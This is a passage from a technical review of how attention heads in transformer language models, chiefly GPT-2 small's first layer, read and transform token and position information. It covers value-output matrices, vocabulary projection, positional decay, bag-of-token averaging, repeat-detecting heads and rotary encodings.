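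The first head's W_OV therefore stayed random throughout training. In a high-dimensional stream, a random matrix maps each token's embedding to a different new vector that is nearly perpendicular to all the embeddings. This was enough because the second layer learned to recognise the new vectors. The second layer's own W_O needed training, since its output has to point along the unembedding vector of one particular character. So a head needs a W_OV that fits W_U if it raises the score of the right token, but a head that labels a position only needs one that maps different tokens to distinguishable vectors.

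Bhargav and Gu looked for both kinds of transfer in one layer of a trained model. The model receives a sequence of lists, each with 40 numbers, and has to predict the next list. Each list is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant list, a_n = c a_(n−1) + d. The model has three layers, eight heads per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. All but one of the first-layer heads attend to the previous position.

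The first layer's value-output map was applied to vectors from the residual stream, and each coordinate of the output was plotted against the same coordinate of the input. The points lay close to a line through the origin with a slope between 2.1 and 2.5, and R² was 0.83. Here R² measures how close the output comes to a plain multiple of the input, as it would be if the heads simply copied. It doesn't measure linearity, because multiplying by W_OV is linear whatever the weights are. For random input vectors R² was 0.598, so the heads copy real stream vectors more faithfully than arbitrary ones.

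The matrix itself didn't look like a copying matrix when plotted, and Bhargav and Gu suspected that the heads were also writing outside the 40-dimensional subspace spanned by the embeddings. They reported that 84.15% of the information moved by the heads was outside this subspace. That figure is a ratio of lengths, and it is about what chance would give, because a random vector in 128 dimensions has around 83% of its length outside any particular 40-dimensional subspace.

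The two results are also hard to reconcile. If the input vectors lay within the embedding span, an R² of 0.83 would leave at most about 41% of the output's length outside that span. The position vectors might explain the difference, since the model adds them to its inputs and they don't have to lie in the span. In that case, much of what the heads copy would be information about position rather than content.

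Even without these problems, the model would be a poor guide to language models. It has no vocabulary, and Bhargav and Gu trained it on a single numerical task. Each of its heads is half as wide as the residual stream, which is more than enough to carry all 40 input numbers. A head in GPT-2 small, by comparison, has 64 dimensions for a stream of 768.

### The value-output product as an associative memory

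Bietti and colleagues explain their results by treating weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors and return the second when given the first. The idea is much older than transformers. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) applies it to image-generating networks and cites classic work by Kohonen.

To store a pair, one multiplies the input vector, written as a column, by the output vector, written as a row. This outer product is a matrix, and the memory is a weighted sum of such matrices:

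W = Σ_i α_i u_iᵀ v_i

If the inputs u_i have length one and are perpendicular to each other, looking up u_k gives

u_k W = Σ_i α_i (u_k · u_i) v_i = α_k v_k

because every other dot product is zero. For a copying head, u_i would be a token's embedding and v_i the same token's unembedding vector. For a head that leaves labels, v_i could be almost anything, as long as it differs from token to token.

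Writing a weight matrix as a sum of outer products is informative only if the vectors in the sum are ones the model uses for particular tokens or positions, because the singular value decomposition writes every matrix as such a sum. Bietti and colleagues tested this by multiplying the matrix by each stored input and checking whether the result had a larger dot product with the intended output than with any other. In their simplified model, the trained matrices learned the expected pairs. The fit became slightly worse late in training when the final linear layer was trained alongside the attention layers, perhaps because both had begun to do part of the same computation.

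Real embeddings can't all be perpendicular, since GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions. Random unit vectors are nearly perpendicular, with typical dot products around 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768. A lookup then returns the right output plus a little of every other stored output. Kohonen observed that a matrix can store more pairs than it has dimensions if one minimizes the total error instead of requiring exact outputs. Interference is greater within a single head, where all the pairs share 64 dimensions and random unit vectors have typical dot products of 0.125. Trained embeddings of related tokens also overlap more than random vectors do, so a lookup for "cat" returns some of what the head stores for "dog".

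A memory of this kind is linear, so if the residual stream contains a token embedding plus a position vector, the matrix looks up both and adds the results. If the matrix has nothing stored for the position vector, that vector adds nothing to the output. Linearity also means that the matrix can't store a separate output for a combination. If a head attends equally to "hot" and "dog", it writes half of its output for "hot" plus half of its output for "dog". Producing an output specific to hot dogs requires a nonlinear step such as an MLP.

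It is uncertain how well this picture describes a full language model. Bietti and colleagues ignored normalisation, and their main analysis used random embeddings and single heads without the low-rank bottleneck. They list learned embeddings and factorised value-output matrices among the topics that still need study.

### Projection into vocabulary space

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, worked out head tables for a larger model, GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a head's table is W_E W_OV W_Eᵀ. For each of a few heads, they listed the 50 pairs of tokens with the largest entries. Some heads mostly connected parts of words, while others had pairs related to gender, geography, spelling, a part of speech or a particular topic. They chose these heads by hand, so the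 lists don't show how many of the 384 are this easy to interpret.

Dar and colleagues also used the transpose of the embedding matrix in place of an inverse, which they would have needed to translate exactly between stream vectors and vocabulary weights. People can only read a vector's few largest entries, and with the exact inverse they tried, those entries gave a poor idea of the whole vector. A transpose approximates an inverse when embeddings spread evenly in all directions, but trained embeddings don't, so the argument for the transpose rests on tests showing that it works reasonably well for GPT-2 medium.

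Dar and colleagues checked the method on 60 film reviews by comparing the top tokens for the stream with the top tokens for the parameters most active at that point, including columns of W_V and rows of W_O. The lists overlapped more than they did for randomly chosen stream vectors. In another test, they fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 to judge whether reviews were positive, then projected the changes in its weights. Most groups of parameters gave words such as "amazing" and "incompetence", but the attention heads' W_O and the MLP's output matrix, the two that write to the stream, did not.

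*VISIT* (2023) compared projections before and after multiplication by W_O. Before it, the value vectors did not match the tokens that other parts of the model promote, as expected if their coordinates are arbitrary. After it, they did match, and the match grew with depth before dropping somewhat in the final layers. Vocabulary projection is therefore least informative near the start of the model, where heads read embeddings almost directly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes the method's main limitation as its assumption that intermediate vectors occupy the same space as the output vocabulary. If a first-layer head wrote labels for later layers, projecting its output would give a list of meaningless tokens, even if later heads could use those labels.

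For heads in later layers, the input side needs adjusting too, because the stream by then contains much more than the embedding. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) lists several adjustments, such as passing W_E through the first MLP before multiplying by W_OV. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) reports better results when the first MLP's output is included. With this change, one head in layer 16 mapped objects to their categories, and another mostly returned its input token. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects every unembedding vector onto the subspace that a head reads from or writes to, and lists the tokens with the longest projections instead of pairing tokens.

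### Token and concept subspaces

Another approach is to group heads by what they do and then ask what their W_OV matrices have in common. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) provided such a grouping in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, where they searched four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens.

Their test uses words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contains random tokens, then the word, then the same random tokens again, so a model with induction heads expects the word next. In a second, corrupted prompt, the first half consists of different random tokens, so the model has nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last repeated random token in the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. If this raised the probability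 of "ax" one step later, the head had probably carried more than the next token. They averaged the effect over 1,024 names and phrases to get a concept copying score. For a token copying score, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the very next one.

The two scores weren't correlated, and the heads that scored highest on each hardly overlapped. Replacing the outputs of the top concept heads with their averages made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Doing the same to the token heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it had been copying word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, one of the other three models.

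*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) sums the W_OV matrices of the 80 best concept heads in Llama-2-7b, and separately sums those of the 80 best token heads. Applying either sum to any residual stream vector shows what those heads would take from it.

To find out, they used the classic word-vector test, in which Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing. They fed each word to the model after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", took the stream vector at the word's last token, multiplied it by one of the two sums, and did the arithmetic on the results. An answer was correct if the intended word was the nearest neighbour among all the words in the task. Accuracy was 80% with the concept heads' matrix, compared with 47% for unmodified stream vectors. For capital cities, this matched the model's own accuracy when given five worked examples.

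The token heads' matrix did better on tasks where the spelling changes, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Either matrix worked for plural nouns, but only the token heads' matrix worked for plural verbs, perhaps because a verb's plural form has little to do with its meaning. As a control, the researchers summed the W_OV matrices of all the model's heads. The selected heads beat this control on most of the 14 tasks, but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

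Calling what the sums select a "subspace" is slightly inaccurate. A single W_OV in Llama-2-7b has a rank of at most 128, but the sum of 80 of them has the full rank of 4,096, so strictly speaking it discards nothing. Feucht and colleagues therefore set all but the largest singular values to zero and repeated the arithmetic. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 of the 4,096 values left.

This result comes from a workshop paper about one model, and adding matrices from different layers assumes that those layers represent words in roughly the same way. The vectors came from inside the model, after earlier layers had combined the pieces of each word. The result therefore shows that groups of heads can separate a word's meaning from its spelling, but not that first-layer heads can do so with a raw embedding.

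## What do the first-layer heads of a trained model carry?

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in its first attention layer, numbered 0 to 11. The model dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current ones, but researchers still study it because its weights are public and it is small enough to examine one head at a time. The first layer is the easiest to start with because its heads read only token embeddings and position vectors, so their attention patterns follow directly from the weight matrices and the text.

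### Six terms in an attention score

Kamoda and colleagues put the first layer's input, (e_j + p_j) / σ_j, into the formula for the attention score and multiplied out. They get six terms. Three contain the embedding of the attended token:

e_i W_QK e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + p_i W_QK e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b e_jᵀ / σ_j

The other three have the attended position in its place:

e_i W_QK p_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + p_i W_QK p_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b p_jᵀ / σ_j

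Here W_QK includes the linear part of layer normalisation, and b is the query bias multiplied by W_Kᵀ. The model divides the total by 8 (the square root of 64) before the softmax.

One experiment removed the terms one at a time from heads 1 and 7 and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The two terms that pair a token with a position had the least effect. So how strongly these heads attend to a given distance depends little on the current token, and how strongly they attend to a given token depends little on the current position.

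In most heads, the last term, b p_jᵀ / σ_j, rises almost linearly with j. A head can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so the nearest tokens get the highest scores. The softmax turns this linear rise into an exponential decay with distance. If the score rises by 0.02 per token after the division by 8, the attention weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 tokens, and if it rises by 0.5, every two tokens. Nothing in GPT-2's design favours nearby tokens, so the model must have learned this slope in training.

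The term with two position vectors, p_i W_QK p_jᵀ, oscillates but also rises near the current position. The oscillations almost disappear after the softmax. Kamoda and colleagues checked the prediction on web text at position 500 and found that head 7's actual attention pattern was close to the one predicted from its position terms alone. Head 1's pattern differed from its position-only prediction because its token terms vary much more than its position terms.

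The first position in the text is an exception because its divisor σ_j is unusually large. Its score before division is negative, so the large divisor brings it closer to zero and above the scores around it. The first token therefore gets a lot of attention in a short text, but in a longer text the scores of nearby tokens can exceed its score.

### Groups of heads

Taking the softmax of the position terms alone gives a head's positional pattern, the attention weights it would have if every visible token were the same. These patterns, together with the tokens that each head favours, suggest the following groups:

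- Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five tokens or so. This is the range a head needs for detokenization, in which early layers combine the pieces of a word or phrase.
- Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have a pattern that decays over about 50 tokens.
- Heads 1 and 5 attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, head 1 to nearby ones and head 5 to copies at any distance.
- Head 11 spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole text, and its role is unexplained.

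The groups are not sharply separated. Head 10, for example, puts about a quarter of its attention on nearby copies of the current token but otherwise behaves like the rest of its group.

### The averaging heads as a bag of tokens

The six heads with the 50-token pattern are half of the layer, and one simple formula approximately describes what they write together.

Fix the current token, say " the". For a given head, let P_j be the exponential of the position terms for position j (after the division by 8) and C_j the exponential of the token terms. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the attention weight is

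a_ij = P_j C_j / Σ_k P_k C_k

The positional pattern is π_j = P_j / Σ_k P_k. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by Σ_k P_k gives

a_ij = π_j C_j / D, where D = Σ_k π_k C_k

The denominator D makes attention hard to analyse because it depends on every token in view. Suppose three positions have π = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their tokens have C = 4, 1 and 1. Then D is 1.6 and the weights are 0.5, 0.19 and 0.31. If the first token is replaced by one with C = 1, D drops to 1 and the second token's weight rises from 0.19 to 0.3, although the second token and its position haven't changed.

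When a head averages over many tokens, however, D hardly varies from text to text. If the tokens were independent draws from some distribution, its variance would be

Var(D) = Var(C) Σ_k π_k²

For a head that spreads its attention evenly over m tokens, the sum of its squared attention weights is 1/m. With the same Var(C), D therefore fluctuates about a third as much for a 50-token head as for a five-token head. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend to few tokens and have a high Var(C), so D can't be treated as constant for them.

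Real tokens aren't independent, and D varies with the kind of text. It varies most for heads 6 and 8, because head 6 attends more to keywords and head 8 attends more to function words such as "the" and "of". The Bible, with its many line breaks between verses, gives a below-average D for head 6 and an above-average D for head 8. The special token that opens a text also has a large C, which weakens the output of all six heads over roughly the first 50 to 100 tokens.

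With D treated as a constant for each head, the only part of the attention weight that still depends on position is π_j, and that is similar for all six heads. Everything else depends only on the attended token t, and one can collect it into a single vector:

E(t) = Σ_h (C_h(t) / D_h) (e_t / σ_t) W_OV(h)

where h runs over the six heads and W_OV again includes the linear part of layer normalisation. E(t) is an extended embedding, a vector that several components together write for a token and that depends on that token alone. Apart from constants and a position part, the six heads write

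Σ_j π_j E(t_j)

This is a decaying average of one vector per token, and it contains almost no information about word order. If the weights fall by a factor of e over 50 tokens, swapping two words three tokens apart changes their weights by about 6%, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" look nearly the same.

If each token had its own coordinate and all the weights were equal, the result would be a list of word frequencies, known as a bag of words, which classifiers such as spam filters have long used. Six heads of rank 64 can write to at most 384 dimensions, so the extended embeddings of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens must overlap. Still, apart from head 11 and the two heads that attend to repeats, only these six attend more than about seven tokens back. Any information in the first layer about a passage's language, topic or style must therefore come mostly from which tokens the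 passage contains.

The position vectors require two further approximations. The divisor σ_j depends on both e_j and p_j, so the token terms also depend slightly on position. Beyond the first 100 positions, though, σ_j depends almost entirely on the token, because the position vectors all have a length of about 3.35 and are nearly perpendicular to the token embeddings (the average cosine similarity is about 0.05). The approximation is best near the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window and worse towards the end.

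One test of the calculation's overall accuracy uses neuron 1710 in the first MLP, which responds to religious text. The test takes D from a fixed control text, treats the six other heads as if they attended only to the current token, and computes the direct path exactly. The predicted input to the neuron rises and falls with the real input and mostly matches it on whether the neuron fires, but it is off by about ±0.5 at individual tokens. This error probably comes mainly from treating every current token as if it were " the".

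That is encouraging, but it's a fairly easy test. The neurons tested were the ones the formula had selected, so the averaging heads matter a lot for them. Whether an error of ±0.5 matters depends on the later layers. Many second-layer heads have almost purely positional patterns, and if they average over many tokens, much of the noise should cancel. If later layers use the exact value at each token, the approximation leaves out information they use.

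### Heads that attend to repeats

In heads 1 and 5, the term e_i W_QK e_jᵀ is largest when the two tokens are the same. Kamoda and colleagues plotted this term for random pairs of tokens and found a bright diagonal line for head 1, with scores of up to 127. Head 7 had no such line, and its scores stayed between −35 and 31. The match is not always exact, as head 5 groups the full stop, the comma and " and" together.

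Suppose that a token t occurs at positions j_1 to j_n, the last of which is the current one, and that the head's weights on them, w_1 to w_n, sum to one. The embedding is the same every time and σ hardly differs, so the head writes

(1/σ) (e_t W_OV + Σ_k w_k p_{j_k} W_OV)

The first part is the current token's embedding multiplied by W_OV. It is the same whether the token has occurred once or ten times. The head also produces it when the token is new, because the token matches itself and the head attends to the current position. Heads 1 and 5 therefore add something like a second copy of the token embedding at nearly every position, although each W_OV preserves only 64 dimensions of it.

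Only the second part shows whether the token is a repeat. If " Rasmussen" occurs at positions 200 and 500, head 5 attends about equally to both, and at position 500 it writes the average of p_200 and p_500, transformed by W_OV. If the word is new at position 500, the head writes only p_500, transformed the same way.

Neuron 1168 in the first MLP shows how the model can use this difference. Head 5's position part raises the neuron's input at early positions and lowers it at late ones, almost linearly. With this slope alone, a new word at position 100 would get a higher input than a repeated word at position 500. Most of the other heads attend to nearby tokens, so their position parts depend only on the current token's position, and they cancel the slope. For a new word, the position parts of all components add up to about −0.2 from position 200 onwards. For a repeated word, each 100 tokens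 of average distance to the earlier copies adds about 1.0. The neuron therefore fires for words that recur about once a paragraph but not for common words that recur every few tokens. It is unclear how later layers use the neuron's output.

### Which heads pick out real word pairs?

Detokenization requires a head to attend to the right nearby token. From "iens", for example, it should attend to " sap", because together they spell " sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues tested all 12 heads for this without running the model, using only the token-token term:

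1. Fix the current token, and compute e_i W_QK e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come before it.
2. Rank these tokens by the result, and compare the ranking with how often each one really comes directly before the current token in a large collection of web text.
3. Express the agreement as an AUROC, a number that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.
4. Repeat this for every possible current token and average the results.

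When the current token is "iens", " sap" scores highest in the whole vocabulary in both head 4 and head 7. For "tarian", the top match in head 4 is "Liber". For " Jackson", the top three matches in head 7 are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

The table shows the averages and the range of each head's positional pattern. Its last column comes from a manual reading of the highest token scores and is only a rough guide.

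| Head | Range | AUROC | Tokens that score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50 tokens | 0.73 | related words, especially sport and coding |
| 1 | nearby repeats | 0.40 | the same token |
| 2 | about 50 tokens | 0.55 | related words, especially fiction and geography |
| 3 | last few tokens | 0.63 | beginnings of the current word |
| 4 | last few tokens | 0.69 | beginnings of the current word |
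| 5 | repeats at any distance | 0.29 | the same token |
| 6 | about 50 tokens | 0.79 | parts of unusual names and of code |
| 7 | last few tokens | 0.88 | beginnings of the current word |
| 8 | about 50 tokens | 0.44 | related words, especially cars and drugs |
| 9 | about 50 tokens | 0.40 | words of the same kind, but not too similar |
| 10 | about 50 tokens | 0.62 | the same token; for pronouns, a possible referent |
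| 11 | nearly the whole text | 0.81 | words from games and fiction |

The two rankings agree on head 7, which attends to the last few tokens and has the highest AUROC. Both also indicate that heads 1 and 5 have a different role, since a token rarely comes directly after itself. The rankings differ on heads 6 and 11, which have the next-highest AUROCs but attend far beyond the previous token.

The two columns disagree because the range is calculated as if all tokens were the same, while the AUROC leaves out distance. At position 400, with an even positional pattern, the previous token starts with 1/400 of head 11's attention. To get half of it, that token would have to score about 48 points higher than each of the others before the division by 8. So although head 11's token term favours words that often come just before the current one, the head will usually collect such words from all over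 the text. Words that form pairs also tend to occur in the same texts, so a head specialised in topics can get a high AUROC without putting any words together.

Head 6's highest scores go to missing parts of words, mostly in foreign or invented names and in code. Code might explain the head's long range, since an opening bracket can be many tokens away from the closing one. It's reasonable to count head 6 in both groups.

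Heads 3 and 4 have lower AUROCs than one might expect from their range. The short-range heads each cover somewhat different parts of the vocabulary, and averaging over all current tokens would hide this specialization.

The AUROC may also overstate head 7's performance. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, including pairs like "in London", so a head can do well just by giving high scores to common words. Head 7's token-token term does this, giving " in" a score of about 15 on average, whatever the current token is. But the bias term b e_jᵀ / σ_j, which the AUROC leaves out, tends to be higher for rarer tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.68 between this term and token frequency in head 7. In the full score, the preference for common words is therefore weaker than in the token-token term alone, or even reversed.

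A word that is already a single token doesn't need detokenization, so something should switch the process off. They also acknowledge that their analysis of the weights doesn't show what. The analysis covers only the first layer, but the pieces of a word continue to combine in later layers.

The groups and the AUROC depend on W_QK and the position vectors, not on W_OV, so they don't show which parts of an embedding the heads carry. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give some idea of what the heads output. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) describes SAEs trained on attention layer outputs and uses them to examine every head in GPT-2 small. One can split each feature's direction into 12 slices, one per head, and take the longest to show which heads write the feature.

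For the first layer, this mostly agrees with the table. Nine of the ten features that depend most on head 5 are about repeated tokens. Six of head 8's top ten track the context, including one for texts about cars, and head 9 has features for headlines, nutrition facts and lists of nouns. Head 1 matches less well, because its top six features are all variants of the word "of". The paper estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have several unrelated roles, so the table's single label per head is too simple.

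### How much carries over to rotary models?

Most newer language models use rotary position encoding. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this method groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product only the difference between the two angles matters, which leaves a single rotation R(Δ) for the distance Δ = i − j:

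score = x_i W_Q R(Δ) W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_head

In the first layer of a rotary model without biases, only the term with two token embeddings remains of the six, and it now depends on the distance Δ between the tokens. Each pair of coordinates contributes roughly a constant times cos(φ + θΔ), where θ is the pair's rotation speed and φ depends on the two tokens. The exponential of the term no longer splits into a position factor and a token factor, so the first step in deriving the bag of tokens fails.

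A rotary model can still have both kinds of head. The fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, so it can separate the previous token from the one before it. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token turns only about 3 degrees over 50 tokens. Over that range, distance has almost no effect on a head that relies on slow pairs, which suits an averaging head.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) gives direct evidence for short-range heads. It shows a previous-token head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B and finds that such purely positional heads rely mostly on the fastest pairs. Previous-token heads can also appear in later layers. In the model that *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines, which keeps content and rotary position in separate parts of the key, the strongest ones are in layers 2, 3 and 10.

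Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, offers a rotary counterpart to the weight analysis of GPT-2. He splits the score into the part that remains when Δ = 0 and the change that the rotation makes, and compares their sizes:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Q (R(Δ) − I) W_Kᵀ‖² / ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖²

where Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the length of the context. If ρ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on distance at any of these values, whatever the input. A high ρ only means that they can.

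Bento computed ρ for every head in four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads match tokens by content, so they should have a low ρ. The rank correlation between ρ and how strongly a head behaves like an induction head was between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. This supports using heads' weights to sort them into positional and content-based ones. But ρ is averaged over all distances, so it doesn't distinguish a head with a range of five tokens from one with a range of 50, and the results aren't specific to the first layer.

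*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scores all 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for positional and symbolic (content-based) behaviour and finds that symbolic behaviour predominates. Llama, which uses rotary position embeddings, thus has the same broad types of head as GPT-2 small. The more specific result, that half of the first layer's heads share one decay curve and together write one extended embedding per token, has so far been shown only in GPT-2 small.

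Rotary models add no position vectors to the residual stream, so if a head like 1 or 5 attends only to the current token and earlier copies of it, its output is the same whether the token is new or repeated. The output could show a repeat only if the head attended to something else, such as the first token of the text, when there was no earlier copy.

### The first MLP as part of the embedding

GPT-2's first MLP reads the residual stream after the first attention layer, and its output seems to replace the token embedding for most later purposes. Deleting this MLP ruins the model's predictions, while deleting any other single MLP does much less damage. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, note that earlier studies of GPT-2 small had repeatedly found that the first MLP's output was often more important than the embedding itself in circuits that depended on which token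 was at a position.

They therefore define a token's "effective embedding" as the first MLP's output for that token with attention switched off. No other token can influence this output, so it is another extended embedding, produced by the MLP instead of the averaging heads.

Their main evidence comes from running GPT-2 small on 3,000 web documents and subtracting each token's original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP added its output. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model got no net benefit from the direct path's copy of the embedding after that point.

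The likely reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If a token's embedding stays in the stream until the end, it adds e_i W_Eᵀ to the next-token scores, which is its dot product with every embedding in the vocabulary. The dot product of a vector with itself tends to be large. With the toy embeddings from earlier, "cat" would add 5 to the score of "cat", 3 to that of "dog" and 1 to that of "the". The direct path therefore predicts that each token will repeat immediately, which is rarely right, and the rest of the model has to cancel this prediction. An MLP that rewrites the token's identity in other directions avoids this problem. Models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices don't have it, so their first MLP may matter less in this respect.

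Another experiment fits this explanation. GPT-2 small keeps most of its position information in about 50 of the stream's 768 coordinates. Setting the token embeddings to zero in the 30 or so coordinates with the most position information, without changing the unembedding, also lowers the loss. Training could not have found this improvement because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so setting entries to zero in one would do the same in the other.

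The effective embedding only approximates what later layers read. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tested it on head 7 in layer 10, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already occurred. They chose passages where this head was especially helpful, took the two tokens it attended to most, and kept only the component of its key input along each token's effective embedding. Attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and the median change was a drop of 0.09. They then replaced the effective embedding with the stream from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and the first token, so that all the layers before the head could process the token without its context. The median drop was then 0.06, so part of what the effective embedding misses is later processing of the same token. Much of the rest presumably comes from the token's context.

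## Why do similar tokens produce similar features?

A feature that responds when a head has attended to "cat" often responds to "dog" as well. This is largely because, for a fixed attention pattern, the head multiplies both embeddings by the same matrix, and embeddings that are close together usually produce results that are close together.

### A limit on the difference

Suppose a head gives weight A to an earlier position, and let a and b be the embeddings of two tokens that could occur there. Let f be a feature that reads the stream along a column vector r with bias β, so that f = ReLU(x r + β). If the attention pattern and the normalisation divisor stay fixed (the divisor can count as part of W_OV), the argument has three steps:

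1. Replacing a with b changes the head's output by A (b − a) W_OV.
2. Multiplying a vector by W_OV can't stretch it by more than the largest singular value, s_1, so the change has a length of at most A s_1 ‖a − b‖.
3. The feature's input changes by at most this length times the length of r, and ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers.

This gives

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ A s_1 ‖a − b‖ ‖r‖

If several heads attend to the position, their limits add up. For a head that averages over about 50 tokens, the attention weight A is around 0.02, so replacing any one token makes little difference to the head's output, even if the new token is very different from the old one.

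The distance between two embeddings limits how differently a head can treat them, but it doesn't determine which pairs produce similar features. In the toy model, "cat" (2, 1, 0) and "dog" (2, −1, 0) are 2 apart, and the head's only nonzero singular value is 1. With A = 0.75 and an r of length one, swapping one for the other can change the feature by at most 1.5. The swap actually leaves the feature unchanged, because the head reads only coordinate 1, which is the same for both. "Cat" and "the" (0, 1, 0) are also 2 apart, but swapping them changes the head's output by the full 1.5.

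### Similarity after the head

To compare two tokens after the head has transformed them, take the dot product of the outputs:

(a W_OV)(b W_OV)ᵀ = a W_OV W_OVᵀ bᵀ

Writing G for W_OV W_OVᵀ, the cosine similarity of the two outputs is

a G bᵀ / √(a G aᵀ · b G bᵀ)

The singular value decomposition shows what G does:

a G bᵀ = Σ_k s_k² (a · u_k)(b · u_k)

The ordinary dot product of a and b has the same form, but it includes every direction of the stream with a weight of 1. The head replaces these weights with s_k², which is zero for every direction it doesn't read. The head's outputs for two tokens are therefore similar if the tokens agree along the directions with large singular values, even if they differ along other directions.

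The table gives the cosines for the toy embeddings and for the outputs of two possible heads. The first head reads coordinate 1, and the second reads coordinate 2.

| Pair | Embeddings | Head reading coordinate 1 | Head reading coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| cat, the | 0.45 | none ("the" gives zero) | 1 |
| dog, the | −0.45 | none ("the" gives zero) | −1 |

The first head produces the same output for "cat" and "dog". The second produces opposite outputs for "cat" and "dog", and the same output for "cat" and "the".

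Suppose a feature reads coordinate 3 with a bias of −1. With the first head and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier token, coordinate 3 at "the" is 1.5 after either animal, so the feature fires at 0.5 in both cases. It stays off after another "the", so a person looking at its activations might call it an "animal" feature. With the second head, coordinate 3 would be 1 after "cat" and −0.5 after "dog", so a feature with a bias of −0.5 would fire only for "cat".

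Even a head with random weights preserves similarity fairly well. If two embeddings have a cosine of 0.6, a random value matrix with 64 columns typically gives value vectors whose cosine is within about 0.08 of that. So similar embeddings produce similar outputs by default, and W_OV needs training only to strengthen some similarities and remove others. The similarity of the embeddings themselves depends on the text the model trains on.

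Trained heads also differ in what they read. In the four-layer model from Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, the strongest previous-token head reads from a subspace that overlaps little with those of some other heads in its layer. A difference between two tokens can therefore reach the stream through one head but not through another. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compares the output vectors that heads produce across a text. In some heads the most similar outputs belong mainly to repeats of the same token, and in others to different tokens. These similarities are weaker evidence about W_OV because a head's output at a position also depends on where the head attends.

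### Similar outputs from different embeddings

Ignoring normalisation, a first-layer head can write only weighted averages of the rows of one table, W_E W_OV, which has one row per token. The similarity of two rows depends on both W_E and W_OV. For example, a token with the embedding (2, −10, 0) would have a cosine similarity of −0.26 with "cat", but the head that reads coordinate 1 would write the same vector for both.

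A token's nearest neighbours in W_E are therefore an unreliable guide to which tokens a head treats alike, and it's better to compute the product. But training can't shape W_E to suit a single head, because every other head in the layer, the query and key matrices, and the direct path all read the same embeddings.

The direct path matters when the token that changes is the current one. With one head that gives its own position weight A, replacing a with b changes the stream by

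(b − a)(I + A W_OV)

where I is the identity matrix. At the first position of the toy text A is 1, so the stream becomes (2, 1, 2) for "cat" and (2, −1, 2) for "dog". These vectors have a cosine of 0.78, between the 0.6 of the embeddings and the 1 of the head's outputs. Later layers can use either part. A feature that reads coordinate 1 responds to an animal at the current position, and one that reads coordinate 3 responds to an animal that the head has attended to. Coordinate 2 still separates "cat" from "dog", but only at their own positions.

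### Which tokens are alike for a neuron?

GPT-2 small allows a test on real vocabulary. Its six averaging heads together write a weighted average of extended embeddings, E(t). Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses this to calculate how much each token contributes to the input of each neuron in the first MLP:

c_j(t) = E(t) w_j / m

w_j is the vector of input weights for neuron j, and m is the divisor in the layer normalisation before the MLP. As before, the current token is always " the", and the softmax denominators come from a single calibration text. The six heads then add approximately Σ_k π_k c_j(t_k) to the neuron's input, where π_k is the positional weight of the token at position k.

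Two tokens are alike for a neuron if they have similar values of c_j. These values partly reflect how strongly the heads tend to attend to each token, because E(t) contains the factor C_h(t) from the attention weights. Comparing tokens this way therefore captures part of what the fixed-attention argument leaves out.

To find neurons that respond to context, Gibson ranked each neuron's contributions by size, ignoring the sign, and kept the neurons whose 20th-largest contribution exceeded 5. About 100 of the 3,072 neurons passed. In an average over about 50 tokens, the nearest token gets a weight of about 0.02. A token with a contribution of 5 therefore adds 0.1 to the neuron's input, so it takes many such tokens to make one of these neurons fire.

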